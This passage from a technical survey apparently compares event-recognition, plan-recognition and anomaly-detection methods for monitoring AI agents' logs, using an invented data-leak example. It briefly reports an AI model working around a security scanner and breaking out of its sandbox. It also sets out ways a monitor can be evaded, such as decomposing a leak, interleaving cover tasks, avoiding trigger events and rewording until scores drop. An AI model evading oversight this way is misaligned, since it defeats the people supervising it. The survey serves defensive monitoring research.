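| 1 | Mike walking (0.70), Sarah walking (0.46) | 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.322 |
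| 2–20 | Sarah has stopped walking but is still near Mike | 0.322 |
| 21 | Mike walking (0.69), Sarah walking (0.58) | 0.593 |
| 22–40 | Both continue | rises to about 0.8 |
| 41 | Sarah walks away from Mike (0.32) | about 0.8 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.54 |

The probability stays the same between frames 2 and 20 because of inertia. The second start, at frame 21, has a probability of 0.40 by itself, and combining it with the first gives 0.593.

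Skarlatidis and colleagues consider the later rise sensible, because repeated signs of an activity should make an observer more confident. This is right if the detector's errors vary from frame to frame. But suppose a shadow looks slightly like a person, and a start condition gets a probability of 0.1 in each of the 25 frames in a second. Prob-EC treats the frames as independent, so after one second it reports

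$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93.$$

All 25 scores come from the same shadow and are worth little more than one.

### When the definition is wrong

Skarlatidis, Paliouras and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition*, treat the detected activities as given and put the uncertainty in the rules. Their system learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples, so an interpretation of the video that breaks a rule is less likely but not impossible. Inertia can also have a weight. The probability that a fluent still holds then falls when nothing confirms it, at a rate that depends on the weight.

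They tested this on 19 CAVIAR sequences with 12,869 frames, again with hand-annotated activities as input. They compared it with the same rules without weights, and with a conditional random field, a statistical model that learns from examples which labels go with which activities, without rules. In a further test, they erased stretches of 20 frames from the input.

| Method | F1, moving together | F1, meeting | F1, moving together, with erased frames |
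|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.751 | 0.762 | not tested |
| Weighted rules with fading inertia | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| Statistical model without rules | 0.797 | 0.897 | 0.53 |

The fixed rules missed 36% of the cases of moving together, even though people had prepared their input. One cause was a rule that ended the activity whenever the pair were more than 34 pixels apart, while the annotators labelled it as continuing. An analyst who writes patterns for an agent's log can have the same problem, even when the events are certain.

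The last column favours explicit inertia because a rule that keeps a fluent true can bridge a gap in the data. But the weights need care, since the F1 score for meetings fell to 0.411 when the rules were weighted but inertia was strict.

### The probability that a temporal formula holds

Temporal logic can also work with uncertain detections. NSVS-TL, which Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, built to search videos, is a "neuro-symbolic" system, meaning that a neural network interprets the frames and a symbolic program does the reasoning. It first adjusts the detector's scores so that they better match how often the detector is right. It then creates one state for every combination of statements that could be true in a frame. If a school sign is present with probability 0.8 and children with probability 0.7, the four states have these probabilities:

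| | Children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| No sign | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The states of successive frames form a probabilistic automaton. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula, computes the probability that the video satisfies the query. Because the probabilities for one frame don't depend on the frame before, the calculation for "A until B" is short. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the probabilities of A and B in frame $t$, and let $u_t$ be the probability that the formula holds from that frame on. Then

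$$u_t = b_t + (1-b_t)\,a_t\,u_{t+1},$$

with $u = 0$ after the last frame. For three frames with $a = 0.9, 0.8, 0$ and $b = 0.1, 0.3, 0.9$, this gives $u_3 = 0.9$, $u_2 = 0.804$ and $u_1 \approx 0.75$. The shadow problem applies here too, because the formula treats errors in different frames as independent.

Choi and colleagues found that the choice of detector greatly affected results, even with the same temporal reasoning. On "A until B" queries over Waymo driving videos, F1 scores ranged from 0.20 with the weakest detector to 0.83 with the best. On harder queries over another collection of driving videos, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.52.

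They also gave lists of the detected objects to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked which frames satisfied the query. NSVS-TL scored 9–15% higher than GPT-4 on the driving videos. GPT-4 got sharply worse once videos reached about 1,000 seconds, while NSVS-TL stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds. These language models are now several generations old, so the comparison is out of date. Regardless of the language model it is compared with, NSVS-TL is limited because it interprets each frame separately. It can find a man on a horse but not a man falling off one.

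Speed was another obstacle, because a system that asks a vision model about every statement in every stretch of video needs a separate call for each pair. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cut the average from 1,206 calls to 56 by asking about all the statements at once and using a lighter model to skip frames that looked irrelevant or repetitive. The average time to answer a question fell from 550 seconds to 42, and for hour-long videos from 936 seconds to 64.

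Accuracy on questions about the order of events in long videos rose from 61.9% to 67.1%. The same vision model reached 59.6% with evenly spaced frames and no temporal logic. The faster processing alone lowered accuracy to 60.2%, and the gain came from choosing better segments to show the model that writes the answer. So the result concerns question answering more than event detection. The shortcut would also be risky in a monitor. It treats frames that the faster model rejects as containing none of the events, so the monitor would permanently miss any event in them.

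### Written patterns against learned ones

A neural network could also learn the whole composite event from examples, without a symbolic layer. Han and Srivastava (2024) compared the two designs in *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches*, using sound and wrist-motion data rather than video, but with the same stages. They joined five-second clips of nine actions, such as walking, eating and washing, into five-minute sequences. The task was to detect three hygiene problems, including eating without having washed one's hands in the previous two minutes.

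In the neuro-symbolic design, a neural classifier identified the action in each clip with 91% accuracy, and a hand-written state machine tracked the sequence of actions. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.83 over the three problems. The best purely neural detector reached 0.30 after training on 10,000 sequences.

The gap is large, but the test favoured the state machine. The researchers had generated the correct labels using state machines with the same rules, so the state machine detector had the exact definition of each event, while the networks had to learn it. The scoring also required a flag in exactly the right clip. One network found between 89% and nearly 100% of the events of each kind, but its precision was only 3–49% because it tended to flag many clips in a row. The networks were small, and the results are weak evidence about current models.

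The state machine found only 28% of the cases in which someone used the toilet without washing their hands. Han and Srivastava suspect that a single mistake in recognizing washing or walking was enough to cause an error. A falsely detected "wash" would make the state machine miss the case, just as a false approval makes the rules for agent logs miss a leak.

### The two inputs compared

| | Video | An agent's log |
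|---|---|---|
| Did the event occur? | The detector gives a score | Almost certain for the call itself, less certain for its effect |
| What does it mean? | Often plain once the event is certain | Often unclear, because the same call serves many purposes |
| How large is one event? | The system's designer chooses the number of frames | The tool's developer decides, and one shell command may do many things |
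| Which events are missing? | Anything out of view or too faint for the detector | Anything done outside the logged tools |
| When did it happen? | Each frame has a time, but activities have blurred edges | Exact, if the log has timestamps |
| Who did it? | The tracker can confuse people | The account is exact, but several people or agents may share it |
| What is hidden? | The contents of a bag | The contents of a script, or the file behind a link |
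| Can the observed party shape the record? | Yes, by hiding or by acting a part | Yes, by choosing the tools, file names and wording |

The most important difference is in the first two rows. A camera system may be only 60% sure that somebody left a suitcase on a platform, but if it is right, a guard knows what has happened. In the invented log, the agent certainly sent the link at 15:00, but the record doesn't show whether the recipient is an auditor or a thief. The contrast isn't absolute, because the guard still doesn't know whether the suitcase's owner has only gone to buy a ticket.

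Missing events also carry different weight. If a detector doesn't report a handshake, the hands may have been out of view. If every call has to pass through one gateway that records it, a missing call is strong evidence that the agent did not make it through that gateway. This doesn't extend to approvals, which people can give by telephone. (A person or agent who can alter the log afterwards poses a separate problem.)

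Identity is easier to establish in a log than in video. In CAVIAR, the tracker may assign the identifier of a person who has left the scene to an object that appears later, so the rules have to determine again whether the identifier refers to a person. A session identifier in a log is not normally reassigned in this way.

Deciding how much counts as one action is difficult in both video and logs. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a scheme for labelling agents' traces, lets several logged events make up one action and has a separate field for the tool results and customer messages that support the label. Two actions can start at the same event, so a log can't always be divided into consecutive pieces with one action each.

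### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, so their traces contain both images and logged events. If the agent in the invented log worked this way, the log would reliably record that it clicked a particular point on the screen at 15:00, but whether it clicked "Send" or "Save draft" would have to be inferred from the screenshot.

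Matching clicks to screen images takes care. *Work2Skill* (2026), which records people working on a computer, stores each click's time, the button's name where available, and a reference to a video frame. The frame's timing may be approximate, and checking what the click did may require a later frame. Other collections store one screenshot per action, and *VeriCUA* (2026) requires each collection to specify whether its screenshots show the screen before or after the action. A program that assumed the wrong order would attribute each change on the screen to the neighbouring action.

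Some platforms also record an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. This is closer to a tool log than video is, because it names the buttons directly. But the trees are long, so *VeriCUA* shortens names to 110 characters and shows at most 150 lines at a time. A monitor with the same limits could miss the end of a long file name.

If a video has no accompanying record of clicks, a program has to reconstruct them from the frames. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) does this for tutorial videos by giving a model about one frame per second to follow the events, sharper pairs of frames from before and after each detected screen change, and the narrator's words. *CUA-Master* (2026) also searches the narration for words such as "click" and "drag", then has a model reject screen changes that no user action caused. Both systems produce training examples for agents.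 A recording of an agent at work has no narrator. The agent's written reasoning might replace the narration, but it could be misleading.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests how well models can reconstruct an action from pictures alone. It uses recordings of people doing office tasks on Linux. Models from eight families were shown 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken just before and just after an action, and had to identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, typed text or keyboard command. The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks but only 0.76 for drags. In another test, the models had to put three screenshots from one recording in order. The best model got 65.1% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and models often made the mistake of repeating the order in which they were shown the screenshots.

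These scores are probably higher than a monitor would achieve, because human reviewers removed every case where the pictures did not settle the answer, keeping 2,013 of 3,209 candidates. Pillai and colleagues divide the computer's state into parts and explain that so many cases are ambiguous because a screenshot shows only one of them. It doesn't show the clipboard or what a background process is doing, and a saved file may differ on screen from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar. Copying customer records to the clipboard could be the most important step for a monitor to see when detecting a leak.

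A company that runs a screen agent can avoid much of this difficulty because its own software passes the clicks and keystrokes to the computer. The company can record them exactly and use the pictures only to work out what they meant.

### What carries over to logs

The symbolic layer works on logs almost unchanged, because it never handles pixels. Prob-EC is useful wherever a program has to guess an event's type. Suppose a user writes "yes, go ahead" and a language model gives a probability of 0.7 that this approves the outside recipient. If everything else in the log is certain, the leak rule gives

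$$1 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.3,$$

and the company can decide whether a 30% chance of an unapproved transfer justifies stopping the call. A system that rounded 0.7 up to "approved" would raise no flag.

Some assumptions that hold for video fail on logs. Repetition helps a video system when its errors vary from frame to frame, but a program that assigns types to tool calls usually makes the same mistake every time, as happened when the keyword "ack" matched the Slack tools. Prob-EC would have computed a higher probability each time the mistake was repeated.

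Fading inertia is also a poor fit for logs. Confidence that two people are still talking can reasonably fall when the camera loses sight of them, but a share link works until it expires or someone removes it. Fading would therefore have the same weakness as a short deadline in RTEC.

Error rates measured on ordinary recordings may not hold against an attacker. The actors in CAVIAR were not trying to defeat the detector, whereas an attacker can rename a script or reword a message until the monitor's score drops.

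Finally, probabilities about events don't help when the events are certain. Every recorded event in the invented log and its benign twin has probability 1, so Prob-EC gives the same answers as the ordinary Event Calculus. The agent's reason for acting is still uncertain, and representing that uncertainty requires assigning probabilities to the agent's possible goals.

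## Inferring the plan behind the actions

Plan recognition infers an agent's goal from its actions. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Researchers have worked on plan recognition since the 1970s, at first so that computers could follow stories and help their users. Most methods assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone.

### What the agent knows about the observer

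Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, separates "intended" from "keyhole" recognition. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the agent arranges its actions to make its intentions clear, as people do in conversation. In keyhole recognition, the observer can't assume this. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, use "keyhole" more narrowly, for an agent that doesn't know about the observer or react to it. The hardest case, and the one these methods cover least, is an agent that knows about the observer and hides from it.

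A language-model agent may help the observer, be unaware of being observed, or hide from the observer. An agent that writes out its plan before each call helps the observer if it does so honestly. An agent that files invoices is probably unaware of a monitor if its prompt doesn't mention one. The OpenAI model that worked around a security scanner was hiding from the scanner, but not from anyone who read its messages. In a decomposition attack, the user hides the plan, and the agent may know only four small tasks, so the observer has to recognise the plan of the user and the agent together.

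### Matching actions against a plan library

Kautz's method uses a plan library, a stored set of known plans broken down into steps. His small example has four plans.

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to a bank |

Suppose somebody gets a gun. Nothing follows from the library alone, because it only says that hunters and robbers get guns, not that everyone who gets a gun hunts or robs. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so every action belongs to some plan in it:

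$$\text{get gun} \rightarrow \text{hunt} \lor \text{rob bank}, \qquad \text{go to bank} \rightarrow \text{rob bank} \lor \text{cash cheque}.$$

If the same person then goes to a bank, both actions could be part of a robbery, or the person could be going hunting and also cashing a cheque. Kautz prefers the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which is the robbery. If the observer knows there was no robbery, the method instead infers two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque.

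This preference is risky for a monitor. An office agent might export records for one colleague and e-mail a link for another, and the fewest-plans rule would tend to interpret the two tasks as a single leak. The data in the events can prevent this mistake. In another of Kautz's examples, a user copies the file `foo` to `bar`, copies `jack` to `sprat`, and deletes `foo`. The library contains two plans that start with a copy. A user can rename a file by copying it and deleting the original, or modify a file by making a backup, editing the original and deleting the backup. Because the user deleted the original `foo`, the first copy must belong to a renaming. The second copy could still belong to either plan. The file names make it possible to separate the interleaved plans, as `c.csv`, `c.zip` and *L* would in the invented log.

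Interleaving also creates a computational problem. In the worst case, the number of ways to group $n$ actions into plans grows like $2^n$, which is over a million for 20 actions. Kautz suggests assigning each new action to the most recently active plan that it fits, which makes the growth linear in $n$. An attacker could exploit this shortcut by starting an innocent plan just before each step of the harmful one.

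Kautz's theory also assumes that every action serves a consistent plan, but people make mistakes and change their minds. As a partial fix, he suggests adding an "error" plan for each action, with that action as its only step. A leaker still couldn't pass off four calls as four mistakes, because one leak is a simpler explanation than four errors. But the fix doesn't cover a user who abandons a sensible plan halfway. Kautz's method can't recognise a plan missing from the library, and when several plans fit equally well, it lists them without ranking them by likelihood. For the four calls, it would return "leak or delivery to an auditor".

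### Parsing a real click log

A plan library can also take the form of a grammar. The actions are then like words, and recognising a plan is like parsing a sentence, except that several sentences may be mixed together and some may stop halfway. Mirsky, Gal and Tolpin (2017), in *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition*, applied this to customers' sessions on the website of a large financial company. Two of their simplified rules are

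```
AddAccount -> login, addName, addCredit
Buy        -> home, transfer, confirm
```

Suppose a customer's actions are `home`, `login`, `addName`, `login`, `addCredit`. One explanation has three trees, one for each plan. In this explanation, the customer started a purchase but stopped after the home page, completed one account addition, and abandoned another after logging in. The unfinished trees also give predictions, for example that the purchase would continue with `transfer`.

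Real sessions were much longer, averaging about 80 entries. With the company's help, the researchers picked out about 20 types of page that a customer has to visit to complete one of the tasks. Keeping only those pages cut the average to about 10 entries, and removing repeated visits cut it to fewer than 4. For sessions in which a new customer added an account, this reduced the average number of explanations from 146 to 1.33. Purchase sessions still had almost nine explanations each. The program, CRADLE, needed less than a tenth of a second per session.

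These shortcuts suit customers' plans better than attackers' plans. Removing repetitions would hide the fact that an agent exported the same table 50 times. CRADLE also discards explanations that contain more plans than average, or four or more different plans, although an attacker may well hide one plan among several others. Mirsky and colleagues hoped to detect fraud eventually, but their 150 test sessions were all purchases or account additions, so the test doesn't provide a detection rate for fraud. The program found a completed task in only a small portion of the sessions, although the company's analysts had labelled every session as containing one. The customers may have given up, or the program may have missed some of their steps.

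### Computing plans from a model of actions

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaces the plan library with a model of each action's preconditions, effects and cost. An ordinary planning program can then work out plans that nobody has written down. The observer still has to list the candidate goals and give each one a prior probability.

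For each goal $G$, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions $O$ in the right order, with cost $c(G,O)$, and the lowest-cost plan that does not, with cost $c(G,\neg O)$. To enforce this, Ramírez and Geffner give each observed action an extra effect, a marker that becomes true only if the marker of the previous observed action is already true. The last marker must be true at the end of the first plan and false at the end of the second.

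The difference between the costs is the extra cost of avoiding the observed actions,

$$d(G) = c(G,\neg O) - c(G,O),$$

and the likelihood of the observations is a logistic function of it:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\, d(G)}}.$$

The scale $\beta$ expresses how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If avoiding the actions would be expensive, a likelihood near 1 means that the goal predicts them well. If it makes no difference, the likelihood is 0.5. If the actions are a detour, $d$ is negative and the likelihood is close to 0. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors:

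$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

The earlier 2009 version of the method kept only goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan, so one wasted step could rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the difference with an agent that takes a roundabout path across a grid towards one of six destinations. The old method eliminates all six, while the new one at first rates three of them as most likely and identifies the true destination by the end.

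### A leaker, a reporter and an auditor

Suppose that 1% of runs are leaks and 99% are routine reports, and that $\beta = 1$. Avoiding the observed steps would cost a leaker 2 more, while a reporter could do without them at no extra cost. The likelihoods are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88 \quad \text{for the leak}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{0}} = 0.5 \quad \text{for the report},$$

and the probability of a leak becomes

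$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.01}{0.88 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 1.7\%.$$

The result depends heavily on what the other 99% of runs are doing.

| Alternative to a leak | Extra cost of avoiding the steps | Likelihood of the steps | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that doesn't need the steps | 0 | 0.50 | 1.7% |
| An auditor hand-over that needs the same steps | 2 | 0.88 | 1.0% |
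| A task for which the steps are a detour | −4 | 0.018 | 33% |

If the alternative is the auditor hand-over, the probability stays at the prior because the steps are equally likely under both goals. Even if a leaker were certain to take these steps, the probability in the first row would rise only to 2%. Actions become strong evidence of a harmful goal when they make little sense for any innocent one, and how well they suit the harmful goal matters much less.

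The calculation can include the approval as separate evidence. Suppose a company records an approval for 95% of auditor hand-overs and 1% of leaks. Without an approval, the 1.0% in the table rises to about 17%, and with one, it falls to about 0.01%. This distinguishes the invented log from its benign twin, but the company has to know both percentages, and the second is very hard to estimate because confirmed leaks are rare.

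The formula is also approximate because it uses only the optimal plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which contains the observed actions. The actions should have a probability of 25%, but the formula gives 50%. If the reporter had ten equally good ways of working, and only one included the observed steps, a likelihood of 0.1 would be more accurate, and the probability of a leak would be about 8% instead of 1.7%. The method can therefore underestimate how suspicious actions are when people can do ordinary work in many ways.

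Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, including one about network intrusions. A simulated hacker could take nine kinds of action on each of up to 20 machines, and there were about 15 candidate goals, such as stealing information from one server and vandalising another. With 10% of the hacker's actions visible, the method always ranked the true goal first, though on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. With half the actions visible, it always singled out the true goal. It took about 100 seconds per problem with an exact planner and under 5 seconds with an approximate one.

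However, every candidate goal in that test was an attack, so the results show that the method can tell attacks apart, but not that it can tell an attacker from an administrator. The hackers also followed optimal plans, which made them easier to recognise.

### Steps that no plan can skip

Solving two planning problems for every goal is slow, and landmarks are a cheaper alternative. A landmark for a goal is an action that every plan for that goal must contain. A method by Pereira and colleagues works out the landmarks $L(G)$ in advance and scores each goal by the share that has already occurred:

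$$\text{score}(G,O) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks in } L(G) \text{ that occur in } O}{\text{number of landmarks in } L(G)}.$$

Suppose the agent in the invented log can get data out of the company only by e-mailing a share link. The leak then has three landmarks: the export, the link and the message. Compression isn't one, because the agent could link to the uncompressed file. The auditor hand-over has the same three landmarks, while a backup has two, an export and a copy to the backup store.

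| After the event at | Leak | Auditor hand-over | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 (export) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 09:20 (compression) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 11:00 (share link) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 15:00 (message) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/2 |

The backup scores highest until 11:00 only because it has fewer landmarks. The share link doesn't lower its score, since the score includes only actions that a goal needs.

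Landmarks also become less useful as an agent gets more tools. If the agent can attach files to e-mails, the share link is no longer a landmark. If it can also upload files from a terminal, the message isn't one either. Only the export is still a landmark, and the agent also exports records for much of its ordinary work.

### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can rank candidate goals without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,879 problems from a planning benchmark. The models received a formal description of the available actions, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some or all of the actions in a plan. They had to score every goal and name the most likely one, or several if they tied.

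The problems came from four domains. In Blocks World, an agent stacks blocks, with about 20 candidate goals per problem. In Campus, a student moves between locations, and there are two possible goals. Driverlog concerns trucks and deliveries, and Dock-Worker Robots has long plans with many interdependent objects. Both have about seven goals per problem.

| Recogniser | True goal named, 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | All visible | Precision, all visible |
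|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

A recogniser gets credit if the true goal is anywhere in its answer, so it can score well by naming many goals. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average and landmarks named 1.3. This difference accounts for much of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent lead. In Campus, GPT-4o's answer always included the true goal, but with 10% of the actions visible it named an average of 1.9 of the two candidates. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit by the number of goals named.

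GPT-4o hardly improved when given more actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about the domain and failed to combine the evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model when they ran the tests, improved with more evidence but still identified the true goal in only 54% of Dock-Worker problems when given the whole plan. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, reached 93% on the same problems, so general capability doesn't reliably predict how well a model recognises goals.

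The models' explanations contained errors that would also matter in a monitor. GPT-4o claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one. The researchers had hidden some actions without telling the models, and Qwen 3.5 sometimes declared a sequence impossible because a necessary earlier action was missing.

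The prompt may have lowered the models' scores, since it required them to rate the goals before explaining their reasoning. But the benchmark was easier than monitoring in one important way, because the true goal was always on the list.

### Suspicion that builds up

Some detectors look for suspicious behavior without trying to identify the plan behind it. Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe (2012), in *Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions*, built one for cases where no single event justifies an alarm and nobody knows the plan in advance. Their main example is an airport passenger who keeps avoiding security staff.

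The detector works in two steps. It first picks out trigger events, here encounters between a passenger and a guard, and uses models trained on normal and suspicious encounters to estimate how suspicious each one is. It then combines the events into a running score,

$$u_t = \psi_t\,(u_{t-1} + \omega_t),$$

where $\omega_t$ is the weight of the new event and $\psi_t$ makes old suspicion fade. The score fades faster after several normal encounters in a row, and more slowly if the passenger has many suspicious ones on record.

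The weight of an event depends on the passenger's history. If $\eta$ is the number of suspicious events so far, including the new one, and $s$ is the estimated probability that the new event is suspicious, then

$$\omega_t = \alpha\,\eta^{\,s/\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the scale in the planning formula. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, three identical events would have weights of 1, 3.0 and 5.8. A half-turn away from a guard gets little weight by itself but more after a full U-turn.

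Kaluža and colleagues tested the detector in a simulated airport with 100 people, 10 of them guards. They compared it with a simple count of suspicious events and with naive Bayes, which treats the events as independent.

| Method | Suspicious passengers found | Share of flags that were correct | Normal passengers flagged when the method found every suspicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of suspicious events | 61.9% | 46.4% | 100% |
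| Naive Bayes | 85.7% | 58.1% | 27.0% |
| Growing weights | 90.5% | 90.5% | 21.7% |

The first two columns use each method's best threshold. The growing weights clearly helped, but the researchers had adjusted the data so that 20% of passengers were suspicious. The last row implies a false-positive rate of about 2.4%. If only 1 passenger in 1,000 were suspicious, about 1 flag in 27 would be correct.

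They also tried classifying each passenger's raw sequence of movements without first picking out encounters. Only about 10% of the resulting flags were correct, so choosing the right trigger events mattered at least as much as combining them well.

In an agent's log, trigger events might include a refused request, access to a file unrelated to the task, or a message to a new address. As with Prob-EC, repeated misreadings of the same harmless tool call would raise the score, but here the tenth misreading would raise it far more than the first. Snowflake's authorised security testers would also build up very high scores, because their work involves constant suspicious activity. Someone who knows the trigger events can avoid them. Kaluža and colleagues acknowledge that a highly trained adversary might behave normally near guards, whereas their simulated suspects always tried to avoid the guards.

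### An observer that looks for evidence

The observers described so far only read the data they receive. Zhang and colleagues study an observer that can also act to learn more. In their introductory example, an agent is heading for one of two destinations, and the observer can place a single sensor. A detection where the two routes overlap would reveal almost nothing about the destination. If the observer instead places the sensor on only one route, a detection suggests the agent is heading for that route's destination, and no detection suggests the other.

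The observer prefers actions that it expects to make its beliefs more definite. If $b(g)$ is the probability it gives to goal $g$, its reward is

$$R = \sum_g b(g)^2.$$

With two equally likely goals, $R$ is 0.5, and it rises to 1 when the observer is certain of the goal. In the invented log, opening `c.zip` wouldn't help distinguish a leak from a hand-over to an auditor, because both involve customer records. Asking an employee to identify the owner of the outside address could distinguish them.

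Zhang and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with three possible goals and 50 tasks in each of six settings. They counted a run as a success if the observer ended with more than 50% confidence in the true goal.

| Observer | Success, easiest small grid | Success, hardest large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 12% |
| Finds the agent and follows it | 66% | 16% |
| Moves towards the agent's most likely position | 82% | 60% |
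| Plans several moves ahead | 82% | 30% |

The last two observers also use a better method of inference, which counts not seeing the agent as evidence. Given the same observations, this method did better than a passive one in every setting. Planning ahead didn't always help, probably because the program could only search about four moves ahead in the large grids.

A missing log entry can also be evidence. If the company's backups normally reach the backup store within minutes of an export, and the log shows no copy by 11:00, the export is less likely to have been part of a backup. This only works if the log would have recorded the copy.

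The agents in these tests never noticed the observer, but a monitor that asks an agent about its purpose may alert whoever is directing the agent. An agent with a harmful goal can also lie. Asking an employee or checking an internal directory carries less risk.

### How well language-model agents fit the assumptions

These methods of goal recognition assume that the true goal is on the observer's list. This holds fairly well for the legitimate goal because the user has normally written the task down, an advantage that someone watching strangers lacks. Harmful goals are much harder to list. When the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, so a monitor may mistake a leak for an unusual report. As with effect patterns, a list of broad outcomes covers more cases than a list of specific plans. But few people would have listed "submit the benchmark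 results", the goal for which OpenAI's model broke out of its sandbox.

An agent can also have several goals at once, as when it follows a prompt injection while doing the user's task. Ramírez and Geffner's method can treat two goals as one combined goal, but 20 goals make 190 pairs, which would require solving 380 planning problems.

The assumption that agents mostly choose efficient plans is weaker. Language-model agents repeat failed calls, reread files and try approaches that lead nowhere. A smaller $\beta$ allows for this but makes the evidence less useful. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a leak in the worked example rises only from 1% to 1.1%. A company could estimate $\beta$ from its agents' ordinary runs, though the estimate might not apply to an attacker. Extra calls also take an agent very little effort, so a leaker can easily produce a real report as cover.

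Finally, the planner needs a correct model of what every action requires and changes. Intrusion analysts use a rougher model when they link alerts by what one attack step provides and the next requires. A company can describe `create_share_link` accurately enough, but not every command that an agent might run in a terminal. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that actions always have the same effect and that the observer knows the complete starting state. Neither is true when an agent browses the web, where pages change and requests fail. The recorded runs in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge lack state fields, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the starting state. A language model may not need a formal model of the tools, but Gusmão and colleagues supplied one in every prompt, so their results don't show how well it would do without one.

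## Learning what normal sequences look like

An anomaly detection program learns from ordinary traces which sequences are common, then flags those to which it assigns a low probability. Unlike patterns, rules and lists of goals, this doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It could therefore catch a plan that no analyst has thought of, but only if the plan looks different from ordinary work.

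In *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) trace this approach from sequences of system calls to system logs, and then to graphs of how programs and files interact. Researchers have only recently applied it to language-model agents.

### Fragments of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues proposed detecting hijacked programs from short sequences of these calls. A common version of the method slides a window over normal runs, stores every sequence it finds, and counts how many sequences in a new run were not stored.

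Suppose a program normally makes the calls `open, read, write, read, close`. With a window of three calls, the store contains

- `open, read, write`
- `write, read, close`
- `read, write, read`

If an attacker makes the program launch another program, the run might become `open, read, exec, read, close`. All three of its fragments are new, because each contains `exec`.

The method works less well when every fragment is familiar. Suppose an office agent often exports data, compresses it, creates a link and messages a colleague. It also often compresses a brochure, creates a link and messages a client. The four calls in the invented log contain two fragments of length three. The first (export, compress, link) also occurs when the agent shares data with a colleague, and the second (compress, link, outside message) when it sends a brochure to a client. The leak therefore gets a score of zero,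 although the agent had never sent exported data outside before.

A window of four calls would flag it, but would also flag the benign twin. Longer windows also need more training data. Twenty types of event allow 8,000 possible fragments of length three and 160,000 of length four, so ordinary work will keep producing new fragments for longer when the window is four.

### Predicting the next event

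A store of fragments only says whether a fragment is new. A model that predicts the next event can also say how unexpected it was. DeepLog, a system from 2017, trains a neural network on ordinary software logs to predict each entry's type from the entries before it. It treats an entry as normal if its type is among the model's top few predictions. Another option is to score event $e_i$ by its improbability given the last $h$ events:

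$$a_i = -\log_2 P(e_i \mid e_{i-h},\ldots,e_{i-1}).$$

An event with a predicted probability of 50% scores 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10. The probabilities below are invented.

| Event | Predicted probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Export | 10% | 3.3 |
| Compression | 40% | 1.3 |
| Share link | 5% | 4.3 |
| Outside message | 60% | 0.7 |

The message causes the harm but has the lowest score, because people usually create links in order to send them. The detector also has to combine the scores into one verdict for the run. Adding them penalises long runs, averaging them can hide one strange event among hundreds of ordinary ones, and taking the highest ignores all the others.

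### Learned models of provenance graphs

In a provenance graph, the nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each edge is a recorded interaction, such as a program reading a file. Two events that are hours apart in a log can be neighbours in the graph if they involve the same file.

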